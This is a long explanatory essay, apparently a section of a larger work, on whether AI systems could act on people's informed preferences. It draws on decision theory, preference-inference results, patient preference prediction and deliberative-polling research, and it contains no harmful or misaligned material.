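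Less reliable information is worth less. If Fred gets a tip from someone who is right 95 per cent of the time, he will follow it and expect 9.5, so the tip is worth 1.5. If the tipster is right only 75 per cent of the time, A is still more likely even after a tip in favour of B, so Fred will take A whatever he hears and the tip is worth nothing. Its value can't be negative, because he is free to ignore it.

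The general proof works in the same way. Let *f(j, k)* be the probability that an observation has result *k*, multiplied by the expected value of action *j* given that result. A person who acts without looking has to pick one action for all the results together. A person who looks first can pick the best action for each result:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side is the expected value of looking first, and the right side is the expected value of acting straight away. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. It can't do worse by picking the best tax regime for each state than by imposing a single regime on the whole country, since it could always pick the same one everywhere. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the observation shows.

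The theorem has several conditions. Getting the information must not take money, time or anything else the person would rather keep. Looking must not affect what the outcome depends on, as it would if opening the boxes damaged the diamond. The person has to choose by expected value, revise their beliefs by the standard rule of probability, and know in advance that they will do both. The guarantee covers only what they expect beforehand, since even a reliable tip sometimes misleads.

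Above all, the person's values have to stay fixed while their beliefs change. Torsell's reconstruction gives each action in each situation the same value before and after the evidence. Suppose that looking into the boxes would show Fred where the diamond is but also put him off diamonds, so that he left it there. By his present values he would get 0 instead of 8, and the theorem gives him no reason to look. The theorem therefore supports using information to correct instrumental preferences, but it doesn't apply where information would change what a person wants for its own sake.

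Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when values are fixed. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that has 60 possible positions. A glance tells you where the hand is only to within one position on either side. One bet pays $1 if the hand is on an odd number, another pays $1 if it is on an even number, and each costs 60 cents. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you can tell in advance that looking will cost you 60 cents. The example works only if a person can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that this is controversial, and few real decisions are much like the clock.

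Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such agents should decide. This exception probably matters more for people, because hardly anyone could say that a diamond is worth exactly 10 to them, or that they are exactly 80 per cent sure where it is.

The theorem also supports informing people more than it supports deciding for them. Suppose Fred thinks the AI finds the right box only 70 per cent of the time. By his estimate, letting it choose for him is worth 7, less than the 8 he expects from choosing for himself. But hearing its opinion before he chooses can't leave him worse off in expectation. So Fred can have good reason to listen to the AI and to refuse to let it act on his informed preference. If the AI chooses for him anyway, it is relying on its own estimate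 of its reliability, which Fred may not share.

### What a choice reveals

The second step of the procedure, separating final preferences from the world-model, requires the AI to know which parts of Fred's behaviour come from what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't show the AI which parts these are. In their terms, a person's *policy* is what they would do in every situation. Their *reward function* specifies how good each action is for them in each situation. A *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The AI can observe the policy but not the reward function or the planner.

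Fred asks for box A. At least three explanations fit:

- **Fred is rational.** Asking for A is worth 1 to him and asking for B is worth 0, and he always does what is worth most.
- **Fred is anti-rational.** Asking for A is worth −1 to him and asking for B is worth 0, and he always does what is worth least.
- **Fred is indifferent.** Both are worth 0, and he would ask for A whatever he wanted.

An AI that accepted the first explanation would give him A. One that accepted the second would give him B, so he would get his diamond by accident, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to prefer either box. We can construct all three for any policy, however complicated, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. For any reward function, some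 planner would turn it into the observed policy.

More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows the person's entire policy and can predict everything they will do. The AI also can't find a cautious plan that is safe under every explanation of the person's behaviour, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

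The same problem affects beliefs. Suppose Fred likes empty boxes, so that an empty box is worth 10 to him and the diamond 0, and he thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the diamond is in B. Box A then scores 8 and box B scores 2, as before. But when the AI replaces his beliefs with its own, A scores 9.5 and B scores 0.5, and it gives him the empty box. Nobody would interpret Fred this way, because we know that people like diamonds, but we didn't learn that from his choice.

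Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, would not help the AI rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Once the policy is known, each of the three odd explanations of Fred takes only a few more lines of code, so all three are close to the simplest possible. If the AI found a sensible explanation, the version with everything reversed would be about as simple.

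A sensible explanation also has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of someone's planner would have to get the size of each effect right. For this reason Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proving it, that sensible explanations are considerably longer than the odd ones. They do prove that the odd explanations are simple, given a reasonable choice of programming language.

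They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

The AI could also ask Fred why he chose A. But his answer is also behaviour, and the AI would have to make another assumption to treat it as sincere and accurate. That assumption seems fairly safe for boxes, but it is less safe for things people understand poorly about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

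*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders not to resuscitate. It attributes the difference to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. Mistrust involves a belief about how hospitals will behave, and an AI with better information could correct that belief in cases where it is wrong. A cultural difference in what people want isn't a mistake, but a medical record may show only that the order is missing, whichever the reason.

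Some people doubt that beliefs and values can be cleanly separated. A comment under the LessWrong post *Alignment* collects several arguments for this view, including one from Steven Byrnes, who holds that wanting to sit down because one's legs hurt and wanting justice for the oppressed come from the same machinery in the brain, with no natural boundary between them. Another commenter replies that beliefs and values may be fuzzy and changeable but are still real in the ways that matter. That seems right for Fred, whose guess about the boxes is clearly a belief. It is harder to say whether a person's trust in their doctor, or their faith, is a belief or a value.

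People also care about much more than they can show through their actions, as de Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. An AI therefore has to predict most of their values from a small sample, which he calls the value generalization problem. For example, someone may care about the happiness of people their actions will never affect, and no record of their choices could show how much.

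### Wanting things that aren't there

Suppose the AI has worked out what Fred values and is ready to replace his model of the world with its own. His values still have to make sense in the new model. If he values diamonds, this is easy, because any good model of the world will contain something that corresponds to a diamond. But people's values refer to the world as they picture it, and a more accurate model may not contain the same things.

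de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that understands the world through classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If we replace its picture of the world with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the picture at all. The agent then has a goal but no way of telling which situations satisfy it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being a view of what kinds of things exist.

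His solution is to translate between the two pictures. In his main example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see when it is at either end. It then discovers the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looks for a way to match the places in the new corridor to those in the old one so that moving and looking have nearly the same effects in both. In the best match it found, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the new middle place is about equally likely to correspond to either of the old middle places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

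But the two corridors are nearly the same, and de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and needs too much computation for large ones. For bigger changes, Arbital suggests "rescuing the utility function". Someone who values heat, and learns that it is disordered kinetic energy rather than a basic ingredient of the universe, should go on to value disordered kinetic energy. This works because physics has an obvious replacement for heat.

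People can value things that don't exist. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts actually to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing it. Wentworth argues that the problem is general, because people mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. An AI that uses the person's own mistaken world-model will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better one, some of the person's values may no longer refer to anything.

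It isn't obvious what substitution should do in such a case. Suppose a woman leaves out food for her grandmother's ghost. If she learned that there are no ghosts, she might stop, or she might carry on as a way of remembering her grandmother. Neither would be a mistake, and her current values may not determine what she would do. The AI could tell her that there are no ghosts and see how she responds, but it would then be observing a change in her values as well as in her beliefs.

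Telling people things doesn't avoid the problem either, because the AI has to decide what to tell them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI already knows that the genocide matters, it may leave it out of the pictures, and the person will rank that world as highly as the others. If a few of the pictures do show mass graves, perhaps in news reports, the AI may conclude that the person dislikes seeing them in the news, rather than the genocide itself.

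### How well do models predict choices?

These are problems of principle, and an AI might still do well in practice by relying on the assumptions that people share. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well language models carry out the first step, predicting what a person will choose. The study had 267 adults in the United States, who each chose between two lotteries 13 times. With those choices in front of them, they then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices on their behalf. Finally, they made 13 new choices for themselves.

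For each person, Ellis and Huang had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predict the person's new choices. One copy saw the person's first 13 choices, and the other saw only the person's written instructions. People had a reason to take the task seriously, since their bonus could depend on a lottery that the AI had picked for them. They didn't know that Ellis and Huang would score the AI on how well it predicted these new choices, so they had no incentive to choose predictably.

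| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to those choices | 75% |

Random guessing would predict half of the choices correctly, and an AI that knew nothing about the person predicted 65 per cent. Knowing the person's earlier choices added nine percentage points. Two informative choices were enough to match the accuracy the AI reached with written instructions. Instructions seem to have helped less than choices mostly because people have difficulty describing what they want, since the gap nearly disappeared when Claude wrote the instructions. The results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

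The averages include some very easy questions, such as those where one lottery was at least as good as the other in every respect. With access to past choices, the AI predicted 99 per cent of the easy choices but only about 70 per cent of the rest. The economic model did no better than Claude overall, which suggests that much of the remaining error arose because people are hard to predict, rather than from a weakness of the AI.

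The economic model also relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. It treats people as maximising expected utility, with a fixed attitude to risk and occasional random slips. The language models seem to rely on assumptions of their own. When the AI had access to both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent. Two AIs could therefore have the same information about someone and reach different conclusions about what that person wants.

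None of this tests informed preferences. Everyone in the experiment could see the prizes and the probabilities, along with summaries such as the average payment, so the AI had no better world-model to substitute for theirs. The right answer was also always whatever the person actually chose, so an AI that copied someone's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

The experiment even included questions that tend to produce choices some people regard as mistakes. In one pair of options, a person chooses between a certain prize and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. In another, they choose between a 25 per cent chance of the first prize and a 20 per cent chance of the larger one. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so according to expected utility theory a person who takes the safer option in one should take it in the other, but many people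 don't.

The AI has to predict this pattern to score well, but to find informed preferences it would have to decide whether the pattern is an error or a reasonable liking for certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky on a closely related puzzle, in which people disagreed about which choices were rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Their reactions are some evidence of what they would want if better informed, although they may only show that the argument was persuasive.

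People were also poor judges of which AI predicted their choices better. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two to make choices for them, 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance. If people can't tell which AI better predicts their actual choices, their approval is unlikely to be a good check on an AI's account of what they would choose if they knew more.

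### Patients who cannot answer

Medicine comes closer to a real use of informed preferences. When an adult patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, a relative usually has to decide for them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many places the relative must choose what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if able to, rather than what the relative thinks best. Doctors call this substituted judgement. A relative who listens to the prognosis and then works out what the patient would have wanted is doing something very like Yudkowsky's procedure, combining the doctor's world-model with the patient's values.

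According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, relatives rarely predict a patient's wishes with more than 68 per cent accuracy, even when they are close to the patient. Some ethicists have therefore proposed using a computer to help. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor trained by machine learning, which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large survey of older Europeans.

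But a survey records what people want given what they believe about a treatment, and those beliefs are often wrong. Many older adults greatly overestimate the chance of surviving resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, and those who estimate it correctly are less likely to want resuscitation. A predictor that matched every survey answer would reproduce the effects of this error. It would also be wrong to assume that everyone else would change their minds if they knew the real figure, since people who already know it may differ in other ways.

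Other studies have a similar limitation. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted choices between donated kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would wait for them. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 78.2 per cent after seeing three. But the 605 patients were synthetic, and a statistical model fitted to an earlier study had generated their choices. The test therefore measures how well GPT-4 can recover the pattern in that model more than how well it can predict what real patients would choose.

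A more ambitious proposal is to train a language model on one patient's own writing and records, so that it can answer as the patient would. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends this idea against critics who object that language models give inconsistent answers and are sensitive to how a question is framed. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects instead that producing text that sounds like the patient is a different task from predicting their medical choices. The paper allows that the model could succeed if the patient had written something directly relevant to the decision, such as their views on risk or on a particular treatment.

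*Alignment* proposes simply telling a very capable language model to do what a given person would have wanted after careful thought. One reply in the discussion of this proposal is that a model trained only to predict text will produce whatever would be likely to follow that instruction on the internet. If someone asked it for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, it would produce fictional or faulty ones, because nobody has yet written real ones. Similarly, nobody has written down what most people would want if they were well informed. The objection is weaker for models further trained to follow instructions and reason about a problem, but it still applies to any model judged only by how well its answers match what people have already said.

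A direct test would need patients who can still answer for themselves. Researchers could ask each patient whether they would want to be resuscitated, and have an AI predict their answer once they know the survival rate and the condition survivors are usually in. The researchers would then explain these facts and ask again. Counting how many changes of mind the AI predicted, and how many it predicted that didn't happen, would be a better measure than overall accuracy. If few patients changed their minds, an AI that always predicted no change would still be very accurate. The researchers would also need to check that the AI was predicting the patients' answers and not giving its own opinion. The test could only cover facts that a patient can take in during a conversation.

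## How much information is enough?

A patient deciding about resuscitation might need only two facts. Other decisions involve so many facts that someone has to decide where to stop. Suppose Ruth, who is 36, is deciding whether to have a child and is inclined not to. She likes her work and her free evenings, believes her employer offers only six weeks of leave, and doubts she would be a good mother. An AI guided by her informed preference has to decide which version of Ruth to consult. It could be one who has read her employment contract, one who knows how the child would turn out, or one who has somehow lived both with and without the child. Philosophers have proposed standards requiring each of these levels of information.

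### What is available now

The least demanding standard is that Ruth should be calm and know the information available to her. Connie Rosati calls these "ordinary optimal conditions" and, as Norlin (1995) notes in a review of her work, uses them to explain how a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Under these conditions Ruth would read her contract, find that the leave is six months, and perhaps change her mind. If her doubts about being a good mother come from a recent row with her sister, she would wait for the feeling to pass before deciding. This standard corrects most plain mistakes, and anyone can check the result by telling Ruth the facts and asking her.

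It leaves out whatever nobody has discovered yet. Ruth may carry a gene for a serious illness that no laboratory can detect. Her informed preference would not reflect that risk until someone developed a test. The preference might then reverse, although nothing about Ruth or her possible child had changed. That is a strange result if informed preferences define what is good for her, but much less strange if the question is only what a helper could reasonably do for her now.

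A superintelligent AI would also change what information is available. If it could predict the illness and explain it to Ruth in ten minutes, the prediction would be available in the ordinary sense, and the only remaining limits would be her time and her ability to understand. Norlin suggests roughly this standard, on which a person knows everything they are capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept it. Norlin also thinks the choice between limited and full information is largely a matter of working out the details, and that it matters more whether a theory lets the good vary with a person's own viewpoint. That may be right about the theories, but what an AI would do for Ruth depends on those details.

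### All the relevant facts

Harsanyi's definition requires all the relevant factual information, whether or not anybody has it. The undetected gene now counts. If Ruth's employer will close in two years and the work she likes will disappear, that counts too. Learning about the gene might make her surer that she doesn't want a child, and learning about her job might make her less sure.

Many of these facts are about the future, and some depend on what Ruth decides. The AI would have to work out what would follow from each choice, and until it did, nobody could check its answer by telling her these facts. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant, which is harder than it sounds.

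### Making the facts vivid

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt returned to available information but demanded more of the person who has it. His "cognitive psychotherapy" has someone bring the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, while nobody praises, rewards or pressures them. Brandt counted the desires that survive this as rational. The procedure is meant for people like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who know what will happen but aren't moved by it. Ruth knows that babies wake at night and that some parents become close friends with their grown children, but she has never pictured either in any detail. She might be quite certain that she doesn't want a child after picturing fifty bad nights, but not after picturing dinners with a grown daughter.

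The result therefore depends on what Ruth pictures and how often, and a bad night is easier to picture than forty years of a relationship. Repetition can also wear away a desire that had nothing wrong with it. Someone who vividly imagined digestion before every meal might stop enjoying food, but it would be odd to conclude that they never had good reason to enjoy it. Conversely, a fear of motherhood that Ruth picked up as a small child might persist however often she pictured the facts, and it would then count as rational under Brandt's procedure.

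### Knowing what each life would be like

Railton's definition, which Shemmer quotes, requires a person to be "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". Shemmer shows how theorists reach such a demanding standard by repairing a simpler one. They might begin with what someone would desire given full information about an option and its consequences. But the person may not understand the information, so they add the capacity to understand it. Many also add information about all the alternatives, though Shemmer is not sure they need to. Some effects can't be conveyed by description. Someone choosing between two films could understand everything written about both and still not know how each would affect them. To cover such effects, theorists add experience of every life the person could lead.

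Political scientists have a similar idea. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it.

This could change Ruth's answer more than anything in her contract. Many parents say they could not have imagined how much they would love their child. If Ruth had lived with a daughter for thirty years, she might find it unthinkable to choose a life without her. She might feel the same about her work and friends if she had spent those years on them instead. The standard would let her judge each life from having lived it rather than read about it, but the experience may also change her, and it is an open question whether one mind could take in both lives and compare them. The standard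 also makes checking harder. An AI cannot give Ruth thirty years of motherhood to see how she responds, so she would have to trust its prediction of what she would say.

### Every truth

The most demanding standard comes from the philosopher Michael Smith. He holds that a person has most reason to do whatever an omniscient and perfectly rational version of them would do, or would advise them to do. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, collects passages in which Smith describes this agent as having all true beliefs. These would include the truths of logic and mathematics and, if there are any, of philosophy.

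Some of those might matter to Ruth. She wonders whether being born can benefit a child who would otherwise never have existed, and whether it is wrong to add another person to a crowded planet. She would not find out by living both lives. If there are answers, an omniscient Ruth would know them, and they could outweigh everything she knew about sleep, work and love.

According to Baker, Smith has a good reason to require so much information, because even a perfectly rational agent will choose badly if some fact is missing. The agent also needs to be certain of the facts. If it even slightly doubts that a venture will succeed, it might rationally hold back when the venture would have succeeded.

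But if there are truths about what is good for Ruth, an omniscient Ruth would know those too. She could report them, and what she wanted would no longer matter. To avoid this, the theorist has to separate facts about value from ordinary facts and exclude them from what she knows. That seems to exclude the answers to the questions about being born and about a crowded planet, although those questions were the reason for going beyond Railton's standard. Baker's main argument is that an omniscient agent is impossible, because someone who already knew what they would do could not rationally deliberate about it.

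### Which facts are relevant?

Baker explains in a note why Smith can't avoid requiring omniscience by saying that Ruth needs only the relevant facts. Smith's theory explains what Ruth has reason to do by what her ideal self would choose. The theory would be circular if Smith also used Ruth's reasons to determine which facts her ideal self needs.

Smith's original answer, in 1994, came from Bernard Williams. A fact is relevant if knowing it would dispose the person to act in a certain way because of something they already desire. This avoids the circle, because it doesn't depend on which reasons are good. But it also lets in facts that seem like they shouldn't affect the decision. Suppose Ruth's mother-in-law has been telling the family that Ruth could never cope with a baby. If Ruth heard about this, she would want to prove her wrong, and she might have a child mainly for that reason. The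 remark is relevant by Williams's test, because her mother-in-law did make it and it would move Ruth through a desire she already has.

Someone who wanted to push Ruth towards a particular choice could find plenty of material like this without telling her anything false. They could play her an accurate recording of a baby crying at three in the morning, and repeat it a hundred times. Williams's mention of existing desires might rule out the recording if it changes her choice just by wearing her down. But it wouldn't rule out showing her a photograph of her best friend's newborn on an evening when she feels lonely and wants company.

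Whether a fact would change someone's choice also depends on what else they know. Perhaps Ruth would have a child even if the local nursery closed, and even if her mortgage payments rose, but not if both happened. If the AI tested the two facts one at a time, it would find neither relevant. To be sure of missing nothing, it would have to test every combination of facts, and 30 facts have more than a billion. Giving the modelled Ruth all of the facts would be simpler, but that leads back towards omniscience. Baker describes a harder case, in which someone already convinced that they will do one thing may also become insensitive to other facts that would otherwise have changed their mind. This makes knowledge of one's own future choice relevant by Williams's test, and Baker argues that Smith can't rule it irrelevant without begging the question.

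Alternatively, we could call a fact relevant if it *should* change the choice. The length of Ruth's leave would then count, unlike her mother-in-law's remark. But somebody who thinks that family honour is a good reason to have children would count the remark too. To settle this, we need a view about what makes it a good idea for Ruth to have a child, and we were supposed to learn that from her informed preference.

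Perhaps Ruth could decide which facts count. She might say that she doesn't want to have a child out of spite, and ask the AI to ignore facts about her mother-in-law. This is in the spirit of CEV, which would consider only the parts of a person that the person would want considered. It seems a good way to exclude influences she already distrusts, but it works less well for facts whose importance she underestimates. Someone who has always slept well may think broken sleep is trivial and ask the AI to ignore it, and this might be the sort of mistake that information ought to correct.

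An AI that treats informed preferences only as evidence avoids the circularity, because it can judge relevance in the ordinary way, as a doctor does when deciding what to tell a patient. But the more facts the AI can choose from, the more its choice can determine Ruth's answer.

### A standard that someone could check

Shemmer proposes to limit the information by asking what an informed self could justify. Suppose Ruth receives a message that her fully informed self wants her to want a child. She would be unreasonable to acquire that desire just because of the message. Shemmer argues that an informed self who respects her autonomy could want this for her only if there were a justification that she, or someone she has good reason to trust, could in principle understand. What is good for her then depends on her present stable desires and on information that is "at least in principle, publicly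 available".

Shemmer tests this standard on several cases. It works well for a man about to drink petrol that he believes is gin, because somebody could show him what is in the glass and he already wants to stay alive. It works less well for someone who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and whose informed self has tried vanilla and loves it. Unless vanilla has some feature that the real person already wants, the informed self's enjoyment explains why the informed self prefers vanilla but gives the real person no reason to prefer it.

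Even if such a link exists, we may be unable to verify it. An informed self might report that mango gives exactly the delight the real person once got from a certain ice cream, but no observer could compare the two feelings. Shemmer adds that the informed self's tastes would keep changing, because each moment of life brings new experience. Advice based on those tastes would change too, leaving no definite answer about what is good for the real person. Advice based on the real person's stable desires and on public facts doesn't have this problem.

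The drawback is that the standard can no longer correct some choices that look like clear mistakes. In one of Shemmer's examples, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama. He couldn't have learned this beforehand from any public fact about the film, so the standard can't count the drama as better for him. In another example, a man who despises gay people has an informed self who spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, came to respect him, and now wants to move to San Francisco. Most readers will think that the man's life would go better if he changed in the same way. But by his own standards, he could only conclude that his informed self had gone mad. Shemmer accepts that these verdicts are counterintuitive, and leaves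 open whether to give up the theory or the intuitions.

Facts about the length of Ruth's leave, her health and her finances all pass the test. The fact that she would come to adore a daughter passes less easily. If she already wants a close, lifelong relationship, evidence about how often parents and children have one counts, because it is public and bears on what she wants. But the fact that motherhood would make her want such a relationship doesn't count if she doesn't want one now.

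Shemmer may draw the limits of public information too tightly, at least for a world with very capable AI. A system that had correctly predicted how thousands of people would react to films would have a public track record. The man presumably wanted to enjoy his evening, so he could reasonably trust the system's warning about the Bond film without sharing anyone's private experience. Shemmer would object that a theory meant to explain pleasure in terms of desire can't rely on a standing desire for pleasure. That is a problem for the theory, but the man could still use the prediction.

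### Distance from the person

Yudkowsky suggests a different way to think about limits. His measure of *distance* concerns how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps are that lead to it. It doesn't depend directly on how many facts went in. He distinguishes three grades, starting from the person's actual decision, which he calls "ground zero":

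- At **short distance**, the person would readily agree once someone explained. Fred's preference for box B is an example.
- At **medium distance**, the person would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of his plan to kill Steve here.
- At **long distance**, the person would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky stresses that he doesn't mean outrageous or annoying.

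Suppose the AI studies a million medical and financial records and concludes that Ruth should move to another department before getting pregnant, because the leave there is longer. The advice draws on many facts, but she could understand it in a minute and would probably agree, so the distance is short. Now suppose she would want a child only after spending several years getting to know her friends' children and coming to understand how her upbringing had shaped her fears. She might learn hardly anything new to science, but the distance is medium. If an enhanced Ruth wanted some form of family life for which nobody today has a concept, that preference would be at long distance.

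Even when a subject is difficult, some preferences about it can be worked out with little extra information. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, or how to write a friendly AI, but Yudkowsky thinks it is clear that Fred wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. Similarly, Ruth may understand nothing about genetics and still clearly not want her child to be in constant pain.

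Distance and Shemmer's test can give different results. Shemmer would allow advice that Ruth couldn't understand, provided that someone she had good reason to trust could see the justification. Yudkowsky measures distance from Ruth's own understanding, so advice that only her doctor could understand might still be far from her. His measure also depends on what people are used to. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would see the regret Fred would feel after losing his hatred as similar to his regret at picking the wrong box, and would call the distance short.

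The measure would appeal to an AI designer because it doesn't require a list of relevant facts. Yudkowsky would give distant preferences less influence, and their power to require an action would shrink faster with distance than their power to forbid one. But he calls his quantities ad hoc, and "would readily agree if explained" doesn't specify who does the explaining. A brilliant teacher or salesman could get Ruth to agree in an hour with something she would otherwise have taken years to accept. If a superintelligent AI could persuade her of almost anything, a short distance would be little evidence that she wanted it. A medium-distance preference may also be correct, and an AI that ignored everything beyond short distance would leave some people with serious mistakes that only a long education could remove.

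### A weekend in Dallas

Experiments can help show how much these limits matter in practice, but mainly for the less demanding standards, because researchers can give people only information that somebody already has, and only as much as they can absorb. If modest amounts of information rarely changed anyone's mind, the choice between those standards would hardly matter.

One of the largest tests was America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019. It was a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of the public answers a questionnaire, spends a few days learning about and discussing the issues, then answers it again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 523 registered American voters who completed the weekend. They read briefing papers with the best arguments for and against each proposal,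 talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of opposing experts. The voters rated 47 policy proposals in confidence, so they were under little pressure to agree with each other. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions without attending.

On some proposals, opinion changed enormously:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
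| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade partnership | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | Democrats | 89% | 91% |

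The control group's opinions barely changed, and even some of the participants' opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 to 10, Democrats' average support for taxing capital gains like wages went from 6.35 to 6.49, and Republicans' from 4.61 to 4.58.

These figures suggest that many people's political preferences would change a lot after a few days of careful thought. At least 31% of the Republicans at the event must have stopped supporting the cut in refugees. The share who changed their minds in either direction may well be higher, since people who moved in opposite directions cancel out.

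But the information alone probably didn't do this. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers separated the parts of earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion seems to have been essential. It may have helped people weigh the arguments, which fits the idea of an informed preference. It may also have worked by making them like each other more. Over the weekend, each party's feelings towards the other warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale. A Republican who came to support more visas for low-skilled workers might have learned something about the economy, or might have met someone whose family depended on such a visa. It isn't obvious that we should separate these influences, since meeting the people a policy affects is one way to learn what it does. Still, an AI that only gave a model of each voter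 the briefing papers might predict almost none of the change.

The changes also faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a single score for each participant. Right after the event, participants had moved left on four of the five issue areas and right on the economy. Ten months later they had moved much of the way back, and little difference remained between them and the control group. But just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attribute this gap to a lasting increase in political engagement.

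A voter's informed preference could be the one they expressed on the Sunday in Dallas or the one they expressed the following July. If they had forgotten the arguments by July, it was presumably Sunday's, but if they had kept learning and had met good replies to what they heard in Dallas, it could be July's. Fishkin and colleagues favour the opinions people held when the issues were fresh because, they say, memories fade and people return to their usual company and news. That seems reasonable for a public consultation. But an AI acting for one of these voters would have to decide which version to follow, and the voter in July might not accept being overruled by opinions they formed over a weekend they only half remember.

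### Votes that nobody cast

Political scientists have also tried to estimate informed preferences without informing anyone. Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used survey data to compare people with similar backgrounds who knew different amounts about politics. Suppose that, among married homeowners of the same age, income and religion, 70 per cent of the well informed vote Republican but only 55 per cent of the poorly informed. A statistical model would then give a poorly informed member a 70 per cent chance of voting Republican if they were well informed. Bartels repeated this across many characteristics to estimate how a "fully informed" electorate would have voted.

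Bartels found large effects. In *How smart is the American voter?*, he sums them up by placing people's actual votes about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, using data from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. He found that the public could look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

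The standard of information matters here too. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate* describes a less demanding test that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk applied to the same elections. They took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance as given, and asked only whether the voter had picked the candidate who best matched these. About 70 per cent of voters had. Their test is close to correcting instrumental preferences alone, while Bartels's method also allows information to change policy positions.

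Neither Bartels nor Althaus observed anyone learning. People who know a lot about politics may have been more interested in it to begin with, or had values that led them to follow the news, and those differences could explain their votes. The problem would be obvious if an AI used the same method for Ruth. The people who know most about having children are parents, and most of them had children because they wanted to. If the AI concluded that Ruth would want a child if she knew as much as similar women who are mothers, it would be confusing the effect of what those women learned with the desire that led most of them to have children.

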